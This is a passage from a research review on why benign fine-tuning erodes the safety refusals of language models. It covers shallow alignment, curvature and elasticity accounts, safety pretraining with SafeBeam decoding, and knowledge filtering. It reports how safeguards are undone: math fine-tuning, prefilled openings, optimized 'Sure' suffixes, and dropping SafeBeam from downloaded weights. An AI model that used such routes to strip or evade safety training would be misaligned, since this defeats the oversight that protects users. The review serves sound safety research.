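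The timing fits this explanation. On the chat summaries, the ASR was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end of training, more than 600 steps later. On the database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large early updates spill over from the model's usual opening phrases to its refusals.

If this account is right, taking smaller steps at the start of fine-tuning should help preserve safety training. Two ways to do this are fitting the head first and using the FINCH learning-rate rule, but Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on general benchmarks, not on refusals.

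### Safety training that is a few tokens deep

Early updates could do so much damage because safety training itself changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h|x) = p(first token|x) · p(rest of h|x, first token)

Safety training can make the probability of a harmful answer nearly zero by lowering only the probability of its opening. Once the answer has begun, the rest is as likely as it was before the training.

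Qi and colleagues support this account with three measurements:

- **Refusals start the same way.** Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests.
- **A few words make an untrained model refuse.** The base model of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.
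- **The models differ mostly at the start.** They compared the next-token probabilities of the base and chat models on harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterward.

The shortcut comes from how developers train models. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful content and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

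To test whether the first tokens also explain the loss of safety in fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change them. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a training token, divided by the probability the original chat model gave it. Their method multiplies the token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where a larger β means a tighter limit. At the start r = 1, so w = 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become eight times as likely, w is 0.03 with β = 2 and 0.90 with β = 0.1. They used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. As a control, they also tried 0.1 for every token. The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat in percent.

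| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tight limit on the first five tokens | Loose limit on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The tight limit kept most of the safety and only slightly reduced performance on the new tasks, except that math accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The loose limit, which is close to ordinary training, worked almost as well on summaries and queries. This may be because the constrained runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, though Qi and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the limits rather than this warm-up. Tight limits on the first tokens clearly mattered only on deliberately harmful data, so for benign fine-tuning the table is better evidence for gentle early updates than for a special role of the first five tokens.

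Shallow alignment can be avoided. Qi and colleagues further trained the same model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model lost less safety than the original when both were fine-tuned on benign data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on preference pairs in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

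### Recognizing harm without refusing

Suppression, as in the work of Kotha and colleagues, would mean that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer refuses them. Guo and colleagues propose a specific version, in which a model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining and safety training connects these representations to refusal. In their account, benign fine-tuning disrupts this connection but leaves the representations intact.

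An earlier explanation was that safety training is undone by examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues selected 100 Alpaca examples with little such conflict, using two published methods, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The attack success rate was 53–71%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. Avoiding conflict usually reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. They also write that high-conflict examples did about as much harm as random ones, though their table of scores omits the high-conflict examples.

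The choice of examples seems to matter more in other work. In Max Springer's experiments, 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful data raised Llama-3.2-3B's score to 3.70, while 100 random ones raised it only to 1.76. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or math formatting did the most damage. Guo's training may have been harsh enough to hide differences between examples.

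Guo and colleagues looked for the surviving representations by applying the model's output layer to its internal state after each layer, which shows which tokens each state favors. After benign fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This is the most direct evidence that the signal for refusal survives benign fine-tuning.

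Their other evidence is weaker than it looks:

- **Swapping internal states.** They copied the state after the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the model computes its next-token scores from that state alone, so the swap should restore nearly all of the preference wherever in the network the damage lies.
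- **Adding a refusal phrase.** Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. A base model without any safety training also refuses after such an opening, as Qi and colleagues found, so this doesn't show that anything from safety training has survived.
- **Brief retraining.** Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 did so after 5,000 examples. Without knowing how many examples a base model would need to learn to refuse, we can't tell whether this is recovery or fresh learning. Guo and colleagues checked the repaired models on knowledge and question-answering benchmarks, which don't measure over-refusal.

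Models that haven't been fine-tuned further also seem to represent harm internally without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal state there. From that state, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, more easily the further the answer had gone. This fits shallow alignment, since a model may keep writing an answer that it represents as harmful.

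Guo's results also resemble the two stages that Luo and colleagues found in small models, quick suppression and then slow erosion. Llama's ASR was at its maximum after 100 examples, while its MMLU score kept falling up to 5,000. The two stages are easier to tell apart in Qwen than in Llama because Qwen's MMLU score had fallen only slightly after 100 examples.

### Curvature and drift

The curvature account predicts that a model loses more of a behavior when the loss for that behavior curves more steeply around its weights. For refusals, the relevant loss measures how far the model's answers to harmful requests have moved from those of the safe model. For a small weight change δ it is approximately

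added loss ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. This is the same formula as for pretraining loss, with F as the measure of curvature. Guo and colleagues estimated F by averaging ggᵀ over harmful requests, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal.

The measurements by Guo and colleagues don't support a simple version of the prediction. Extra safety training reduced the largest curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still undid the refusals. During that fine-tuning, curvature in one part of the final layer rose 11-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for a science quiz. They see this sharpening as the cause of the collapse. But their curvature estimate depends on the gradient g, which is near zero when the model is almost certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely. The low curvature after safety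 training and the rise after benign fine-tuning could therefore both be effects of how readily the model refuses.

Changing the curvature directly is a better test. With 100 examples, sharpness-aware fine-tuning gave an ASR 12 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning for Llama and 31 points lower for Qwen. With 5,000 examples, the two methods were within three points of each other for both models.

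Max Springer and colleagues asked why benign updates would reach the sensitive directions at all. F has a few large eigenvalues, and only movement along their eigenvectors does much harm. If 100 of a model's 8 billion directions were sensitive, a random update would have about one 80-millionth of its squared length in them, so fine-tuning on math should be safe.

Their answer is that an update can start out harmless and bend. Let g now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. After a short training time t with very small steps, the weights have moved by approximately

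−t·g + ½t²·Hg

Suppose g has no component in the sensitive directions, but Hg has a component of size γ there. The movement in those directions is then ½γt². If the curvature of the safety loss is at least λ in each of them, the added safety loss is at least about

½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8

which grows with the fourth power of training time.

Fine-tuning can reduce safety even if its initial gradient doesn't affect the weights that safety depends on. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a + ab, and the safety loss depends only on b, with a curvature of 100. At first the gradient changes only a. After time t, a has grown to about t, and the term ab has pushed b to about −t²/2. The safety loss is about 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. If b had moved at a constant speed from the start, doubling the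 time would have multiplied the loss by 4.

The derivation holds only early in training. The simplest form of the proof assumes that the safe model starts with exactly the intended behavior and, most importantly, that γ isn't zero. Max Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety structurally inevitable, but that is true only under these conditions. They didn't measure γ, because computing the second derivatives takes too much computation.

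Their main experiments tested other parts of the theory. The curvature for safety was indeed concentrated in a few directions. They also computed a compressed form of the overlap score δᵀFδ for the actual weight change. This score mostly separated the datasets that did a lot of damage from those that did little after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA training. They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the weight change, so a developer has to run the fine-tuning first.

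These tests don't establish fourth-power growth, and the timing in Qi's experiments seems to be evidence against it. A fourth-power curve starts almost flat, while the ASR on chat summaries reached most of its final value within ten steps. Large gradients on the first tokens would also violate the assumption that the first updates avoid the sensitive directions. The comparison isn't decisive, since the ASR can rise sharply when the underlying probabilities change only a little.

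Formulas based on the geometry at the starting point may also fail over a full training run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, used LoRA to train language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on new facts. Their local formula predicted the effects of small weight changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the formula. Refusals, which they did not study, might break after smaller changes, in which case a local formula would work better for them.

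### A pull back toward pretraining

Developers want to preserve a pretrained model's accuracy on unfamiliar images, but safety training has to change pretrained behavior because base models answer most harmful requests. If fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretrained behavior, it would restore some skills and remove refusals.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data and D₃ a still smaller new dataset. They proved that as D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both D₁ and D₂, but at different rates:

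rate for D₂ ≈ k · (rate for D₁), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would get worse about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same force.

The theorem describes a model trained on D₁, D₂ and D₃ together, but real fine-tuning uses only D₃, after the other training has ended, and the order of training can affect the result. The proof also simplifies the model to a tree of possible texts cut off at a fixed depth. Ji and colleagues say the main theoretical limitation is their assumption about how probability is spread over that tree.

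They fine-tuned three Llama models, saving copies along the way, and compared how easily each copy could learn the answers of a later copy and of an earlier one. The training loss was lower with the earlier copy's answers in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). An earlier copy's answers might also be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

Ji and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster with a little unsafe training before the decline slowed. The researchers interpret this as a fast rebound followed by resistance to moving further from the pretrained behavior.

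Guo's experiments with benign data only partly support the rebound explanation. Models trained on 256 extra refusal examples ended up less safe after full fine-tuning than models with none, which fits a rebound. But models with 10,000 refusal examples ended up safer than those with 256 in all six comparisons. More safety training may therefore help against harmless data even if it makes safety fall more steeply on unsafe data.

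### How the accounts compare

The table separates what researchers proved, what they measured on refusals, and what they assumed or took over from another setting.

| Account | Proved | Measured on refusals | Assumed or argued by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distortion | Errors on unfamiliar inputs in linear networks | Restricted updates often do less harm | Stock opening phrases act like a badly placed head |
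| Shallow alignment | – | Safety training mostly changes the first tokens | Early updates to ordinary openings spill over to refusals |
| Disrupted routing | – | Scores of refusal words still rise inside the fine-tuned model | Rising curvature causes the collapse |
| Curvature | Added loss for small weight changes | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning helps with little data | Sharper pretrained models lose more refusals |
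| Second-order drift | Fourth-power growth, under its conditions | Sensitivity lies in few directions | The coupling γ is large enough to matter |
| Elasticity | Faster loss on the smaller dataset, in joint training | Unsafe data quickly reverse safety training | Benign data have the same effect |

Shallow alignment and suppression explain refusals best, and the two accounts are compatible. If safety training mostly decides how an answer begins, a small change at that point can switch off refusals and leave nearly everything else unchanged. This would explain why 25 steps can be enough. It would also explain why a short phrase or ten examples bring refusals back, although a base model might respond the same way.

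Accuracy differs from refusal in this respect. A model that classifies photographs or solves math problems uses features it built throughout pretraining, and a small change at one point seldom turns the skill off. Developers also train refusals on far less data and against the model's earlier habits.

Some remedies may therefore fail to carry over to safety training. Staying close to the starting weights protects refusals only if the starting model is the safety-trained one. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data might protect general knowledge but not refusals, since most web text contains none. Mixing in a few safety examples would be the closer equivalent, and the fast recovery in Guo's experiments suggests it could work.

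### Longer pretraining and safety

If longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to weight changes, as research on catastrophic overtraining suggests, an assistant built on a heavily pretrained model should lose its refusals more easily. Jacob Springer and colleagues measured perplexity, instruction following and general benchmarks in their experiments, but not refusals.

Ji and colleagues ran the closest test. They took copies of TinyLlama, a model with about 1.1 billion weights, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining, and trained each copy on safe conversations and then on unsafe ones. Copies with more pretraining lost their safety faster at first, and the decline then slowed. In another experiment, larger Qwen models also lost safety faster than smaller ones.

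The result fits both elasticity and progressive sensitivity, so it doesn't favor either. Elasticity predicts a pull toward pretrained behavior that grows with the amount of pretraining data. Progressive sensitivity predicts more damage from any weight change, even random noise. The three copies also came from one training run, so a falling learning rate could explain some of the difference, as with OLMo-1B. The data were deliberately unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a math dataset would have.

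A cleaner test would be to give models with different amounts of pretraining the same safety training, fine-tune them all on harmless data, and compare their ASR and over-refusal. Adding random noise to the weights of the same models would help separate the two explanations, since noise doesn't favor pretrained behavior over any other. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compared how many refusals different models lost, but it varied the kind of pretraining data, not the amount.

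## How does safety pretraining work, and what did its first test show?

If fine-tuning tends to pull a model back toward its pretrained behavior, a developer could try to make that behavior safer. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested this idea on a small language model. Most of the team, which included Lipton and Kolter, was at Carnegie Mellon. Some members also worked at companies with an interest in the subject. Pratyush Maini was at DatologyAI, which curates training data, and Andy Zou was at Gray Swan AI, the security company that Kolter co-founded.

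Their premise is that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that post-training suppresses or redirects the harmful abilities a model picked up in pretraining but doesn't remove them. They also propose an "Outer Onion Hypothesis", in which post-training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behavior but not those it absorbed early in pretraining. Kotha and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the premise, because translating a prompt out of English brought back some of the harmful output that safety training had suppressed.

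Maini and colleagues found that deleting harmful text from the pretraining data made the model less safe, which suggests that harmful knowledge is not the whole problem. Their method keeps most of that knowledge but changes the text the model learns it from. They compare this to raising children, who grow up in protected settings, learn about violence and injustice from adults who explain them, and learn to turn down bad requests.

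### Scoring web text

The first step is to sort web text by how harmful it is. The team took a sample of FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, and had GPT-4o-mini give each text a score from 0 to 5 and a short reason. A text gets the highest score that applies to it:

- **0:** suitable for everyone, including children.
- **1:** mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol.
- **2:** minor personal insults, or mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer.
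- **3:** stereotypes, moderate violence or non-graphic sexual content.
- **4:** slurs, extremist beliefs or encouragement of self-harm.
- **5:** hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts or somebody's private information.

The researchers scored the full pretraining data with two cheaper tools, Qwen2.5-7B with the same instructions and a small classifier they had trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. They gave each text the higher of the two scores because they cared more about catching harmful text than about avoiding false alarms.

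As a result, the combined scorer often gave harmless text a score above 0. Some of the rejected models were much worse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorized sunglasses, flagging it for self-harm and radiation exposure. A smaller Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartners, flagging it for illegal activity.

The classifiers' training data was imbalanced because most web text scores 0, so the researchers gave extra weight to the loss on unsafe examples, multiplying it by 100 for the larger classifiers. They also trained the larger classifiers with LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) to avoid feature distortion. Both problems are familiar from work on distribution shift.

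### Rewriting harmful text

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3. They told the model to keep all the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. For variety, the program randomly picked one of several formats, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends.

The researchers needed several attempts to find good instructions for the model. When they asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, the model left out important facts. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has more than 100 billion tokens.

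In the paper's example, the original web page is a caption for an old postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynchings were, calls them a painful part of the country's history and connects them to racism.

The published part of the conversation leaves out the year and the city, and it places the victims in trees, which the caption doesn't mention. This single example shows that rewriting meant to preserve facts can lose or invent them, but not how often that happens.

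### Refusals and moral lessons

Texts with scores of 4 and 5 were too harmful to rewrite in this way, so the researchers turned them into a dataset of dialogues called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, one speaker makes a harmful request based on the text and the other refuses. The refusal had to be polite, explain what is wrong with the request and offer an alternative where one exists. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, so that the refusals appear in many settings.

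They then had Llama-3.1-8B turn the dialogues into articles like those on educational websites. The third-person articles discuss the ethical principle instead of the particular request. The researchers call this dataset Moral Education.

Adding refusals to pretraining resembles the early exposure that Feng and colleagues studied, so it might help refusals survive fine-tuning on math problems.

### Tagging unsafe text

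The fourth intervention marks unsafe text with a special token, the harmfulness tag. The program inserts the tag before each word of an unsafe text with a probability of 5%, and never inserts it in safe text. The training loss stays the same, so the model learns to predict the tag like any other token.

This makes the model a detector of harmful text. Suppose it predicts tokens perfectly and hasn't yet seen a tag in the current text. Then

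p(next token is the tag) ≈ 0.05 × p(the text is unsafe)

A tag probability of 4% means the model estimates an 80% chance that the text is unsafe. The model can make this prediction at any point in an answer, whereas the safety training that Qi and colleagues examined mostly affected the first few tokens. The researchers also tried tagging 3% and 10% of positions, but tagging 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

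### SafeBeam

The tag does most of its work when the model writes an answer. Beam search is a standard procedure that keeps several partial answers, called beams, and extends all of them before deciding which to keep. Maini and colleagues added a filter and called the result SafeBeam. With k beams, each step works as follows:

1. Extend each beam with each of its N most likely next tokens.
2. For every extended answer, compute the probability that the next token would be the tag.
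3. Discard the half of the answers with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the k most likely of the remaining answers.

Suppose two beams have two extensions each. The four extended answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and tag probabilities of 4%, 3%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Ordinary beam search would keep the first two. SafeBeam discards them because they are the most likely to be unsafe, and keeps the other two.

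The filter compares answers only with each other, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless. On an ordinary question, it may reject the best wording because of a tiny difference in tag probability. If all the answers are harmful, it keeps the less harmful half.

SafeBeam also takes more computation than ordinary beam search, because it runs the model on k × N partial answers at each step instead of k. Because it is in the software that runs the model and not in the weights, anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

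### Results at three stages

The researchers trained a family of models called SafeLM, each with 1.7 billion weights and based on the design of SmolLM2, an existing small model. They pretrained each on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, math, code discussions and synthetic textbooks. That is about 350 tokens per weight, far fewer than the roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the SafeLM models are unlikely to be heavily overtrained.

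The researchers gave all the models the same kind of instruction tuning, in which about 10% of the data taught refusals. For models pretrained with tags, some of the harmful examples at this stage also contained tags. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K.

At each stage, the researchers measured the ASR on harmful requests from four public benchmarks. A classifier model judged whether each answer was harmful. For the base models, the researchers rewrote the requests as the beginnings of texts for the models to continue. The table gives the ASR in percent.

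| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction and safety tuning | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

The paper's main claim is that safety pretraining cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in its chart). Both this result and the drop from 44% to 11% for base models depend on SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining lowered the ASR by about 15 points for the base model and 16 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K. About half of the improvement comes from the rewritten data, refusals and moral lessons, and the rest appears only in the version with SafeBeam.

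All three versions looked safe right after safety tuning, but their ASRs differed by up to 30 points after the math training. A developer who tested only after safety tuning would have seen little reason to prefer one over another.

With ordinary decoding, training on GSM8K math problems raised the safety-pretrained model's attack success rate from 0.7% to 23.0%. Maini and colleagues describe the increase for safety-pretrained models as marginal, but it is large. The math training undid most of the effect of safety tuning in that model too.

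After fine-tuning on GSM8K, each version had a somewhat lower ASR than its base model: 88% of the base model's ASR for standard pretraining, 80% for safety pretraining and 72% with SafeBeam. The simplest explanation is that safety pretraining lowered the level to which the model returned, without making the later safety tuning much more durable. The elasticity account of Ji and colleagues would predict this. The comparison is rough because the base models received differently worded prompts.

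The test used only one benign dataset, GSM8K, which did much less damage than chat summaries did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Maini and colleagues also didn't fine-tune SafeLM on harmful data, so their results don't show how it would respond to someone trying to remove its safeguards.

### Which changes to the data helped

To measure how much each dataset contributed, the researchers trained several versions of the model, each with one more change than the last. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K and the average score on nine general benchmarks, both in percent. None of these versions used SafeBeam.

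| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | – |
| Plus moral education | 23.0 or 20.0 | 42.9 |

Training only on the safest text raised the attack success rate by 5 points. The researchers argue that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the account of Guo and colleagues, since a model without representations of harm would have little to connect to refusal.

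The strict scoring may be another reason. Because the scorer gave many harmless texts a score above 0, the filter also removed some useful discussion of sensitive subjects. A less aggressive filter might have done better, though other groups' findings on filtering are mixed. Maini and colleagues give a single ASR for each version, so it's unclear how much of a 5-point difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

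Training on rewritten text lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 10.2 points compared with training on the safest text alone, but by only 5.2 points compared with training on raw web text. Adding refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5 points.

The effect of moral education is less certain because the paper reports a final ASR of 20.0% in the text and 23.0% in the chart. The chart is probably correct, since its value matches the one for safety pretraining in the main comparison. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but it lowered the ASR by 2.1 points according to the chart or 5.1 according to the text, the smallest of the three gains either way. They added it last, after the other changes had already lowered the ASR, so the measured gain may understate what it could do alone. Its articles were also based on the refusal dialogues, so the two datasets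 probably teach some of the same things.

Adding the tag and SafeBeam lowered the ASR to 8.3%. The model with 23.0% in the main comparison appears to be the untagged model in the last row of this table. If so, the drop from 23.0% reflects both changes, and we can't tell how much the tag would help with ordinary decoding. It would be useful to compare this result with filtering the standard model's answers through a separate harm classifier, which any developer can do without changing pretraining.

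The researchers also tested whether the tags have to be in the pretraining data. When they used standard pretraining and added tags only in instruction tuning, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30%, nearly four times as high as with tags in pretraining. They take this as evidence that safety has to be built in from the start.

The two models in that comparison differ in more than the timing of their tags. Only the model with early tags also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons in its pretraining data, and these brought the ASR down to 23.0% without any tags. A fairer test would give both models the same rewritten data and vary only when the tags appear. The late tags may still have helped, since the model that had them reached an ASR of 30%, compared with 38.8% for the standard model.

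The version of SafeLM that Kolter's lab released probably doesn't include the tags. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, describes scoring, rewriting and refusal training, and the download name includes rephrasing, refusals and moral education but not tags. The best guess for the released model's ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K is therefore 23%, not 8%. Maini and colleagues also released the safety classifier, the refusal and moral education datasets, and the test for base models, so others can repeat parts of the work.

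### The cost to ability and helpfulness

The general benchmarks show almost no loss of ability. The average score was 42.8% for the model trained on raw web text and 42.9% for the one trained with the full set of data changes. But a model this small does so badly on some of the tests that they could hardly reveal a loss. Every version scored 27–29% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, and 19–21% on a five-option test of common sense, about the same as guessing.

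On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, accuracy was 35.2% with raw web text, 34.6% with only the safest text, 33.0% after adding the rewritten text and 33.3% with all the data changes. These differences are small and could be noise. One reason for rewriting text was to restore the factual knowledge that filtering removed, but these results give no sign that it did.

A model with 1.7 billion weights probably couldn't help much with a difficult harmful task, so the ASR here mostly measures whether the model attempts the task. The judge's instructions also exclude answers that only discuss or analyze harmful behavior. Training on rewritten text teaches a model to write such answers, so part of the improvement may come from the model discussing a request instead of carrying it out. That would be a real gain in safety, but it might not hold up if a user pressed for details.

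To check for over-refusal, Maini and colleagues gave the models 300 requests that sound harmful but are not. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. In their results, they write that safety pretraining didn't seem to increase over-refusal and may even have made the model more helpful on such requests. But in their introduction they report "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", and they don't explain the difference.

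The introduction may be referring to SafeBeam. The over-refusal chart compares only standard and safety pretraining, with no separate result for SafeBeam, though SafeBeam seems the part of the method most likely to interfere with harmless answers. A question about medication or the history of a war might raise the tag probability even when the right answer is harmless.

The judge's instructions do include a fifth category, for answers in which the tag appears. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers on the timing of these changes, explains that the model then stops writing and the developer can show a standard refusal instead. If the tag appeared in response to a harmless question, the user would get no answer. Without an over-refusal rate for SafeBeam, it isn't clear how many harmless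 requests a developer would have to turn away to reach an ASR of 8%.

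## When does safety pretraining hold up, and what does other evidence say?

Maini and colleagues used their safety data throughout pretraining. In the follow-up, Sam and colleagues kept the recipe, model size and token budget the same and varied only when the safety data was introduced. They added the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens, and used only the safest web text before that point. They trained a fourth model on the safest text throughout, which amounts to filtering. They also trained one set of models with the harmfulness tag and another without it.

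### Starting early or late

The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems. They also attacked the models with strings of text optimized to make an answer begin with "Sure", a kind of attack Kolter's group developed in 2023. The table shows which starting points gave the lowest ASR.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
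|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimized strings | little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe, which agrees with the earlier finding that filtering alone raised the ASR. SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the tag, so it makes sense that the models trained longest to predict it did best. Sam and colleagues call the optimized strings a surprising exception.

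An earlier start also gives a model more safety data. If the mix stayed constant after safety data was introduced, a model that started at 0% of pretraining got 2.5 times as much as one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this. The difference could explain most of the SafeBeam results, but not the results with ordinary decoding, where models with less safety data were often safer. Those models may have benefited from learning general language first, as the researchers suggest, or from having a larger share of their safety data near the end of pretraining.

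The researchers seem to have pretrained each model only once. Their error bars come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't show how much the ASR would vary between pretraining runs.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Sam and colleagues concluded that starting earlier is generally better, although their charts showed that starting in the middle worked better with ordinary decoding. In the second version, from February, they concluded that the best starting point depends on the setting. Some later papers still cite the January conclusion.

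The follow-up also measures over-refusal with SafeBeam, which the first study did not. On ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, models with earlier starts refused slightly more often under SafeBeam, but the answers they did give were more helpful. With ordinary decoding, they refused slightly less often. Models seldom refuse ordinary requests, so this is an easier test than the first study's 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

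Finally, the team checked whether the models represent harm differently. They trained a linear probe to separate safe from unsafe web text using the internal state after the last layer, with 500 examples of each kind. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random unsafe text above a random safe one. Earlier starts gave a higher AUC, slightly without the tag and more clearly with it. The gain with tags is expected, because predicting the tag requires almost the same distinction that the probe looks for. A higher AUC doesn't show that the model will act on the distinction, since a fine-tuned model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

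### Does filtering harmful text help or hurt?

Filtering made SafeLM less safe, but it has worked well for a different purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that know little about dangerous biology. The team came mostly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. As a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material, they used questions about biology that has both peaceful and military uses.

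Their filter first looked for documents containing at least two keywords. In one version, a small classifier then decided which of these to remove. The stricter version removed all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. On 868 four-option questions chosen because other models couldn't guess the answers from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the one with the milder filter scored 33.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about half of the model's advantage over chance. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, the filtered model scored 44.7% and the unfiltered model 45.7%.

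O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this over ten times longer than models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore any of the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful content.

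SafeLM's refusals, by contrast, mostly disappeared after one pass through a set of math problems. One way to see the difference is to split the chance of a useful harmful answer into two factors:

p(useful harmful answer) = p(model tries) · p(model succeeds if it tries)

Safety training lowers the first factor and removing knowledge lowers the second. Benign fine-tuning can raise the first because the weights still contain the base model's tendency to continue almost any text. It can't raise the second if the model never learned the facts, because benign data such as math problems doesn't contain virology. An attacker has to supply the facts, and O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good data may be the main obstacle. The biology documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

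O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works against knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not against propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which need no particular facts. They tested part of this idea on two SafeLM models, the ordinary one and the one pretrained only on safe text. When they fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also much easier than the ordinary model to mislead with a prompt that contained several examples of harmful answers. These results independently support the claim that filtering alone doesn't make a model refuse. They did not test the SafeLM version with rewritten text and refusals.

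Removing knowledge also has limits, because the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. A model with a search tool could therefore get around the filter. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defenses worked against fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Refusals would still matter because filtering can't remove information that a user pastes into the prompt.

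### Toxic text as useful training data

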